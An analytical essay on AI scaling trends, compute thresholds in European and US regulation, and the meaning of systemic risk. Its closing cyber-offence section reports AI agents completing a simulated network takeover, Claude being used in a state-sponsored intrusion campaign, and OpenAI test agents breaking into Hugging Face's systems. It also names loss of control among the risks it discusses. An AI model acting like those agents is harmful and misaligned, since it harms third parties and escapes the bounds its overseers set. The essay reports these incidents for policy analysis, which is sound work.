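| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | no reliable figure |
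| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | no reliable figure |

GPT-4 was the leading model when Mensch wrote his post. Epoch estimates that the best score among models trained in the older way then rose by about 6 points a year. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which write out their reasoning at length before answering), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. The trend line that Epoch fitted before GPT-6 Astra came out projected a best score of 165.3 for early September 2026. Epoch later scored Astra at 167, slightly above the line and well within the margin of error.

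How much the pace changed, and when, is less certain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so the two coincide only roughly. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined. On the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, progress continued at the old rate. Epoch suggests that developers had not been training for this kind of task, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The index may also have shifted towards skills that reasoning models happen to be good at, as newer benchmarks replaced easier ones. Scores from different periods need to be compared with care, because Epoch moved the index to a new statistical method in November 2026. All the scores here are from before the change.

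METR's figures have a different weakness. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a revised set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May the best models were beyond the range the test could measure reliably. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, that anything above 16 hours is unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The horizons are good evidence of rapid growth up to early 2026, but they can't show whether growth slowed or sped up after that. A 50 per cent success rate is also far below what an employer would accept, and software tasks with a clear right answer are not typical of all work.

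Mensch criticised talk of systemic risk for assuming exponential progress. Whether progress was exponential depends on the measure. The same models improved roughly linearly on Epoch's index, but their scores doubled repeatedly on METR's. Progress had not stalled on either measure by the time GPT-4's successors reached the limits of the tests.

### Which changes produced the gains

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a test of pre-training at the largest scale. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a post on tmychow's personal blog, says its pre-training used ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. To estimate how much improvement to expect from that increase, the post used the trend across eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta had released them within eight months, close enough together for their training methods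 to be much the same. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted, or slightly better. It scored 137.6 on Epoch's index, about 11 points above GPT-4, although two years of other improvements must account for some of that gain.

The Llama models offer some evidence that extra compute brings diminishing returns in ability as well as in loss. On Epoch's index, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. If Meta trained all three on about the same amount of text, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters multiplied the compute by nearly 9 and added 10 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion multiplied it by nearly 6 and added less than 4. The margins of error are wide enough that the true difference between the two gains could be much smaller. Still, more compute produced a better model each time.

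GPT-4.5 was nevertheless a disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the figures.

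Epoch attributes this to reinforcement learning. After pre-training, the developer sets the model problems, scores its attempts and adjusts it so that successful approaches become more likely. Until 2024 most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. They could therefore triple the compute for the later stages while barely increasing the total, and Epoch estimates that doing so helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. It roughly estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep later training at $2 million, and get the same performance. Epoch based the factor of ten on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

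Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a more direct check, because they share a pre-trained base. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133.1 on the index. DeepSeek-R1, released 25 days later and trained with far more reinforcement learning, scores 139.7. The gain of 6.6 points is more than a year's progress at the pace before reasoning models. But R1 also writes much longer answers, so the comparison combines the effects of the extra training and of using more computation on each question.

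Comparing OpenAI's "Pro" models with the standard versions comes closer to isolating that second effect, which comes from inference compute. The Pro models work for longer on each answer. GPT-5 Pro scores only 0.3 points above GPT-5, while the difference is 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These gaps are within the margins of error, and they understate the total effect because the standard versions already reason at length. Inference compute does not count towards a model's training total because it is used when someone runs the model.

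The effect of better algorithms is the hardest to isolate, since reinforcement learning for reasoning is itself a better algorithm. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the older scaling advice to Chinchilla's was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, with larger models benefiting more. Mensch's work on Chinchilla therefore helped make models more capable without extra compute.

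Comparing these models shows how much other sources of improvement mattered. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which score 16 and 21 points above GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much pre-training as GPT-4 and scores 11 points above it. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors.

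Compute still matters for research as well as for the final training run, which is all that Epoch's estimates cover. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of that pays for the experiments through which its staff find better methods. The European Commission does not count most of this research towards the compute figure that the law uses.

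### How the forecast turned out

Mensch's premise has held up fairly well. Returns to pre-training did diminish as the law describes, the largest run of early 2025 was a commercial letdown, and the industry's fastest gains came from methods that hardly existed when he wrote. But his conclusion that large-scale risks were too remote for legislation has not held up, because it follows from diminishing returns only if scaling up pre-training is the only way to make models more capable. Developers found other ways within a year, and progress more than doubled in speed on the best available index. A forecaster in 2023 could not have known that reasoning models would work so well, but algorithms had been improving for years, so it was more speculative to assume that this improvement would stop than that it would continue.

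This evidence supports compute thresholds less strongly than it may seem to. Models have kept becoming more capable, which answers the charge that concern about future models is based on fantasy. But training compute explains less of the difference between leading models than it did when legislators chose the 10^25 threshold. With the same training method, more compute still makes a better model, and a model trained with 10^25 operations is much more capable than one trained with 10^23. When two models were trained with similar amounts of compute, but in different years or with different methods, compute is a poor guide to which is more capable.

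Some people who accept that more compute has made models more capable so far still expect a slowdown. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and compute, expects an appreciable one from 2027. He argues that pre-training now brings much smaller returns, and that scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to take little compute only because developers started from such a small amount. He also attributes much of the benefit of reasoning models to longer answers, which cost more each time the model is used, whereas better pre-training improves a model at no extra cost per question.

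The middle part of that argument has strong support. Epoch cites an estimate that developers were increasing reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning that starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute matches it after eight months, and any further increase then takes about as much compute as scaling up the whole run. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year. It also mentioned possible shortages of good text and of suitable problems to train on. Ord's claim about pre-training is more doubtful, because GPT-4.5 performed about as the earlier trend predicted. Epoch expected developers to return to larger runs once they had learned to apply the new methods at scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to large investments in pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, which fits Epoch's expectation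 but doesn't show how much each contributed.

The evidence from late 2026 does not yet show a slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 69.9 per cent on a demanding coding benchmark, while its predecessor, released two months earlier, scored 56.3, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In an assessment of AI research at Anthropic published the same month, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Globaia's summary. METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If so, AI is helping to find better algorithms, which would offset worse returns from scale. But the assessment covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR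 found most informative. METR also changed its mind several times about where the bottlenecks were.

Ord's forecast concerns 2027 and later, so none of this refutes it. The trend line Epoch fitted before Astra reaches about 170 at the start of 2027, with a margin from 166 to 176, so a best score still near Astra's 167 at that point would be compatible with the old pace. If the best score were still near 167 at the end of 2027, after adjusting for Epoch's change of method, Ord would have been right.

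## Which models a compute threshold catches and misses

A compute threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Lowering it catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both errors, because models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

Nobody can count exactly how many models a compute threshold wrongly catches or misses, because that would require an agreed list of dangerous models. Researchers mostly study cases where training compute is a poor guide to capability, and use capability as a rough proxy for danger.

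### The case for compute and the case against it

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler start from the correlation between compute and capability. Many capabilities, such as finding security holes, are as useful to an attacker as to a defender. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more harm, whether it comes from an accident or misuse.

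Their other arguments are practical. Compute is easy to count and to estimate before training begins, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning how the model works. They also argue that the threshold is fairly hard to dodge, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model.

These practical advantages would not matter if compute did not correlate with risk. Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between the two is too unstable to support a fixed number, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion.

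That example compares parameters, which overstates the difference in compute. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so by the usual approximation the totals are 7.2 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The newer model had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about 5 times less compute. Both totals are also below the European threshold of 10^25, so neither model would have met it. Still, a fivefold saving in well under a year is a large change for a rule that isn't revised annually.

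Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes some existing rules. An initial filter only needs the correlation to hold over large differences in compute, and it does among models of the same date and training method. Hooker's best evidence compares models of different dates, and she is right about those. This matters because a threshold written into a statute in 2023 also has to work for the models of 2026.

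### How capable models end up below the threshold

The most predictable cause is algorithmic efficiency. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the compute needed for any given ability falls. If it falls by a factor r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute / r^t

For an ability that took 10^25 operations at the start:

| Years later | Falling 3x a year | Falling 6x a year |
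|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

A cluster of 10,000 chips that needs 29 days for the first run would need about 26 hours for the last run at the slower rate, and a little over 3 hours at the faster rate. The last figure in the right-hand column is below 10^23, the level the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

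It is uncertain how fast the compute requirement falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so the table's slower column is close to the central estimate and its faster column is slightly beyond the upper end. The estimate predates reasoning models. Epoch AI later estimated, more roughly, that the new training techniques improved models as much as ten times more pre-training would have, which suggests that progress was unusually fast in at least one recent period. But some improvements, such as the switch to Chinchilla's training recipe, help large models more than small ones, so the formula may overstate what a very small run can achieve. The table is probably too pessimistic for a regulator in its lower right corner,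 but not in the middle.

Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold, but describe them as gradual progress that regulators can follow rather than as developers evading the rule. How much these gains matter depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is a specific ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, a fixed threshold misses more models with that ability every year. If the danger comes mainly from abilities nobody has seen before, the models below the threshold are less of a worry, because larger models showed those abilities first and people have had some time to prepare.

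Distillation has a similar effect but works faster, because the parent model's training does not count towards the small model's total. If the parent came from a regulated developer, officials at least had a chance to examine it. That helps less when somebody distils a model without its owner's permission. Anthropic (2026), in a framework for regulating advanced AI, asks for ways for developers to report such "distillation attacks" to the government and to each other. The small model may also lack the parent's safeguards, in which case officials can learn little about it from evaluating the parent.

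The clearest misclassifications come from reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. If such improvements are worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, the range Heim and Koessler cite, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 operations could match an unimproved model trained with 10^25.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are examples of this. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold, while GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 by outside estimates. Yet on Epoch's index V3 scores about 7 points higher than GPT-4, and R1, which was built on the same base model as V3, scores more than 13 points higher. A threshold based on compute alone would cover GPT-4 but not the much more capable R1, unless R1's extra training tripled its total compute.

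The growth of reinforcement learning is also a problem for Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and as many again for reinforcement learning. The model is below 10^25 by their count and at 1.8 × 10^25 by the Commission's. California's SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, also adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. Counting these later stages is better than leaving them out, but neither the Commission nor California counts inference compute, so a user can still get more out of a model after it is classified.

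Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. A model trained on genetic sequences might help design a dangerous organism, even if training it took a small fraction of the compute used for a leading chatbot. If it could do nothing else, the European rules for general-purpose models would not cover it at any size. President Biden's executive order addressed this with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times below its general threshold. Heim and Koessler expect other regulation to deal with part of this danger. That is a fair defence of a rule meant for general-purpose models, provided the other regulation exists.

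### How many models the threshold will catch

The opposite error grows as training runs get larger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 released models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26, with a median of 81 (both ranges are 90 per cent intervals). When the forecast came out in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above the lower threshold and 2 were above the higher one.

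They started from the total supply of computing, on the view that it is easier to predict than the number of models. One estimate had the compute used for AI growing 3.4-fold a year. The record of notable models that Epoch AI keeps implied 6.3-fold for 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, which they admit was a subjective choice:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

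They then assumed that developers would spend 40 per cent of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after. The rest would go to experiments, running models and other uses.

Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 about 90 per cent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25, and almost all the rest went to models in the next tenfold band down. They assumed that a similar pattern would hold. They also guessed that the largest run would take somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. At 50 per cent, at most two developers could train at the largest scale, while at 5 per cent up to twenty could. They then drew models at random for each size band until the band's compute ran out, and counted how many exceeded each threshold.

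Kumar and Manning acknowledge most of their forecast's weak points. Epoch's record includes only models that are notable for their cost, use, citations, performance or historical importance, which lowers the count. The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number that the AI Act covers. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning thought that image and video generators might be exempt, along with models released before August 2025. The Commission has since favoured wider coverage on both points. It treats the generators as likely general-purpose models and gives the earlier models until August 2027 to comply. Kumar and Manning also thought that companies adapting existing models might add many more cases, but the Commission's one-third indicator for modifications has probably excluded most of those. Models available only in China would still be outside the Act.

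The same forecast suggests that many of the newly caught models will be far behind the leaders. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 models a year to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. That makes about 55 from April 2025 to the end of 2028, while the median number of models above 10^25 rises by about 135. On those figures, about 80 of the newly caught models would have used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run when they came out. Whether catching them is an error again depends on what makes a model dangerous. They will be minor models by the standards of 2028, but many will be more capable than anything that existed when legislators chose the threshold.

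A direct comparison with 2026 would need a new count on the same basis. If the counts grew steadily from the April 2025 figures to the two medians, there would be about 65 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026, and about 11 above 10^26. The evidence from individual training runs is mixed. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10^27. The largest 2024 model in the data that Kumar and Manning used was GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25. Growth from there to 10^27 in two years is about fivefold a year, close to the trend they describe. But Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26. If so, even a leading developer is releasing many models well below the largest scale, and the count above 10^26 may be growing more slowly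 than the count above 10^25. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and the 10^27 figure is no better documented than McCandlish's claim.

### The American dispute of 2026

Those two figures come from an argument over whether the United States should adopt Europe's threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules for developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if those developers also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for catastrophic risks involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply "only" to such models and companies. Anthropic also concedes in the framework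 that dangerous models may need less compute over time.

In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, here by burdening smaller rivals. Sacks was still making the charge in July 2026, when he was no longer AI czar but co-chaired the president's council of science advisers (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*).

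Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in August that the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier developers while "advantaging" smaller competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that he pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempt companies below a certain revenue.

The dispute turned to the compute threshold in October, when Anthropic's draft of a federal bill became public. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Sacks replied on X on 17 October in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's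 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Many other critics thought the draft was too weak. Under it, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge, and that the bill would override some state laws. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered what he saw as the four main criticisms. They concerned state law, the power to block models, the level of harm required, and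 whether the draft took account of that summer's incidents, and none was about the 10^25 figure.

On 30 November Amodei called for stricter rules. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), they include mandatory tests by government bodies or licensed third parties, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a more capable model to improve future ones. The government could also stop training if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safety. Sacks objected the same day. EconoTimes reports that he said a threshold of 10^25 was about a hundred times below the training compute of the leading models and could bring in developers of much less capable systems. He also said that rich companies could absorb the cost more easily than small firms and independent developers.

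Sacks and Anthropic were partly measuring different things. Sacks asked whether 10^25 still marks the frontier, and by his figures it does not. Anthropic chose the number as an estimate of the compute needed to train a potentially dangerous model, which could stay the same or fall even as frontier models use more compute. His objection is therefore stronger against the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, than against Anthropic's proposal. But Anthropic's framework offers no evidence that danger begins near 10^25.

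### Whether the revenue test answers Sacks

EconoTimes's account of Sacks's objection leaves out the second half of Anthropic's test. A start-up that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP would have no obligations under the June proposal if it earned less than $500 million from AI and spent less than $1 billion on research and development.

| Developer | Largest model | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Anthropic's June proposal | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
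|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $80 million | $300 million | Exempt | Exempt | Presumed systemic risk |
| Software company | 2 × 10^25 | $600 million | $200 million | Covered | Exempt | Presumed systemic risk |
| Well-funded laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Covered | Lighter duties | Presumed systemic risk |
| Large company with an efficient model | 6 × 10^24 | $2 billion | $2 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Only if designated |

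As far as direct duties go, the revenue test adequately answers Sacks's concern for small firms and independent developers. It also makes the charge of regulatory capture harder to sustain, since Anthropic would bear costs that most of its smaller rivals would not. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* said the rules would reach only a small number of companies. However, the October draft may not include the test. Baker Botts attribute it to the June framework and do not list it among the bill's terms. If the draft dropped or loosened the test, Sacks's complaint about the bill "as written" would be much stronger.

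His word "eventually" also matters, because once cheaper computing has put 10^25 operations within reach of many companies, the rules will rely almost entirely on the revenue test to separate frontier developers from everyone else. The $500 million threshold is adjusted for inflation, but the industry's revenues are growing far faster than prices. A successful software company could cross it without training anything near the frontier. How many do will depend on what counts as AI-derived revenue when a company adds AI to an existing product.

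The way a law counts compute could widen its reach further. If a federal law copied California's wording, a company with $600 million in AI revenue might cross 10^25 by lightly adapting someone else's open model, because the compute used to train the original model would count toward the total and make up most of it. That would bring Silicon Valley companies under the rules in roughly the way Sacks predicted. The European rule for modifications avoids this because it is based on how much compute the modifier adds.

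Legislators have also chosen very different revenue thresholds. California's legislators raised theirs from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections from the bill's opponents, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would class a developer as "large" if it had $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditure, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Nothing in the technology explains this tenfold difference in revenue thresholds, which serve to determine which developers can afford compliance.

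A law that exempts small companies also misses any dangerous models they make. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that, according to Axios, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in at least one comparison. Under Anthropic's test, a developer with a model that strong would be exempt as long as its AI revenue and research spending stayed below the limits. The European threshold does not have this gap, but it puts the full burden on the start-up in the table.

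Raising the compute threshold to 10^27, where Sacks places the frontier, would spare start-ups, but if McCandlish is right, it would also leave out most of Anthropic's own 2026 models, as would California's threshold of 10^26. A legislator who shares Sacks's concern for small developers would lose less coverage by keeping the lower threshold and tightening the revenue test.

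## What systemic risk means and which of these risks have been observed

Legislators who set a compute threshold need to explain what danger it is meant to address. The AI Act calls that danger systemic risk. Mensch complained in November 2023 that the term had no clear definition. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* similarly found no common method for defining systemic risk and called the definitions in the December deal tautological. The final Act kept most of the structure of those definitions.

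### From failing banks to capable models

Economists used the term "systemic risk" for the way one failure can spread through a financial system. If a bank cannot repay what it owes to other banks, some of them may fail too, and worried depositors may then withdraw their money from sound banks. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Philipp Hacker, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lilian Edwards trace the term's history and quote a much-cited definition by Kaufman: "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". On this view, an ordinary bank can be dangerous because of its connections.

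Bank regulators took up the idea in a 1990 report on payments between banks, and it became central to European financial law after the 2008 crisis. The 2010 regulation establishing the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy. This definition already emphasizes the size of the harm and only implies contagion.

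Outside finance, the term's meaning widened further. A 2003 OECD report applied it to systems that society depends on, such as health, transport and telecommunications, and included infectious disease and terrorism among the dangers. The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, lists four categories of systemic risk, including illegal content and harm to elections, without defining the term. It puts duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology.

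The AI Act starts instead from what a model can do. Under Article 3(65), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
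- it can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the firms that build on the model to their customers.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with weapons and cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation.

Only the recital's last example describes contagion in the older sense, in which one failure causes the next, as when one bank's collapse brings down others. In that example, an event sets off "a chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community. A flaw that passes from a model into the products built on it is more like a contaminated ingredient, because the products get it from a shared source rather than from each other.

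### Objections to the definition, and the case for it

Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes a scholarly version of Mensch's complaint in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025). He contrasts the well-documented financial crisis of 2008 with the risks of general-purpose models, which he calls "speculative, diffuse, and embedded within the socio-technical landscape". Financial crises start inside a system that regulators can map, whereas general-purpose models act on elections, hospitals and public debate from outside, so nobody can say where the system ends. Carey also objects that the definition is recursive, because it treats high-impact capabilities as whatever the best models can do. He still wants the models regulated, but he thinks this definition leaves the real decisions to later codes and standards, which developers help to write.

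Officials can apply a relative standard despite the recursion, as long as they can rank the models, just as they can identify the ten largest banks without deciding how large a bank should be. But they can use the ranking only to choose which models to examine, not to decide which harms to look for.

Lawyers also disagree about how much the definition matters for classification. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards argue that a model must have high-impact capabilities and also pose a systemic risk before the heavier duties apply. However, under Recital 111, as published by the European Commission, a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". The Commission refuses to consider safeguards when a provider contests its classification, which fits the recital better. On the recital's reading, the definition of systemic risk hardly affects which models are classified,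 but it matters afterwards, when the provider has to decide what to test for.

The hardest condition to defend is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If only the three best models could break into a well-defended network in 2026, but fifty ordinary models could by 2028, more people would be able to carry out such an attack. Yet the risk might legally stop being systemic, because the ability would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards describe a similar "moving target problem", in which a model loses its classification because better ones appear, even though people still use it just as before. They add that older models can be more dangerous in some respects, since developers have built them into millions of applications and attackers know their weaknesses.

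They would also delete the condition about the EU market, because requiring foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society is enough of a filter. They suspect the condition comes from the Act's legal basis, which lets the EU harmonise the internal market. If so, it may be hard to remove without another legal basis.

Regulators have two good reasons to look at capability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains the first: high-risk rules deal with particular applications, while systemic risk concerns underlying abilities that could have widespread effects before anyone deploys the model for a specific purpose. A regulator who waited for a chain of failures could not examine a model in advance. The second reason is practical, and the critics accept it. Legislators may limit the heavier duties to certain models in order to spare small firms and concentrate enforcement. Once an ability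 is common, restraining one developer also achieves less, because an attacker can use another model. Both reasons support examining the strongest models first. The wording of Article 3(65) goes further and implies that weaker models cannot cause systemic harm, which neither reason shows.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 turned the definition into a list. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four specified risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which reproduces the text, defines them as follows:

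- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from models that enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials;
- cyber offence, from models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers.

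The Code repeats the three conditions of Article 3(65) as essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The capacity to set off chain reactions is only one of six "contributing" characteristics, which also include speed and irreversibility.

Discrimination is missing from the list, although the recital names it. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards report that large American technology companies and people worried about human extinction both wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers. Carey suspects that developers will favour risks they can measure. The Code still directs providers to consider other risks to fundamental rights, but none of these is a fixed item. Leaving discrimination off the list is legally defensible because it is hardly specific to the most advanced models. Biased software was already rejecting job applicants in the 2010s. The critics' objection is therefore mainly to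 the Act, which the drafters of the Code could not change.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give a broader list of risks in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their first draft, in November 2024, defined its categories of malicious use by capability. After discussions with outside experts, they added discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, reasoning that the most likely harm would come from the cumulative effect of AI in critical areas of life.

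Saying that one of the four risks "has been observed" can mean that a model has shown an ability in a test, that someone has been harmed because of that ability, or that the harm has reached a whole society.

| Risk | Capability in a test | Incident in the world | Harm at the scale of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A model takes over a simulated network | A model helps break into a real company | An attack halts payments or power across a region |
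| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | A model helps people with relevant laboratory work | Someone tries to make a weapon with a model's help | An attack or accident causes mass casualties |
| Harmful manipulation | A model changes volunteers' opinions | A covert campaign uses a model on the public | A campaign decides an election |
| Loss of control | A model breaks its limits in a simulation | A model breaks its limits on real systems | Nobody can stop a model that is doing widespread damage |

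A "serious incident" under the Act belongs in the middle column, because the European Commission says a single death or serious damage to property is enough to qualify. The recital's "entire city" or "entire community" is a reasonable standard for the last column. The Act does not require harm on that scale to have happened already. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable effects, though this does not settle whether the law should act on such forecasts.

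### Cyber offence

In 2023 this danger was mostly a forecast. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 listed cybersecurity among the model's risks, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* noted that researchers had already seen most of the listed risks in smaller models.

Since then the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network and measured how far AI agents get in a 32-step attack on it. The steps run from exploring the network to taking full control of it. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Allowing ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and legal thresholds do not count that extra computation.

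In April 2026 the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. For an attacker, the three complete runs matter more than the average. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company's security staff might have noticed and stopped the intrusion.

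Attackers have also used AI models against real organisations. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though some of the login details Claude reported obtaining did not work. These are Anthropic's own findings, and outsiders could check little of the evidence.

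The incident of July 2026 is better documented. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The independent organisations METR and Redwood later published investigations as well, so the basic facts do not depend on OpenAI's account.

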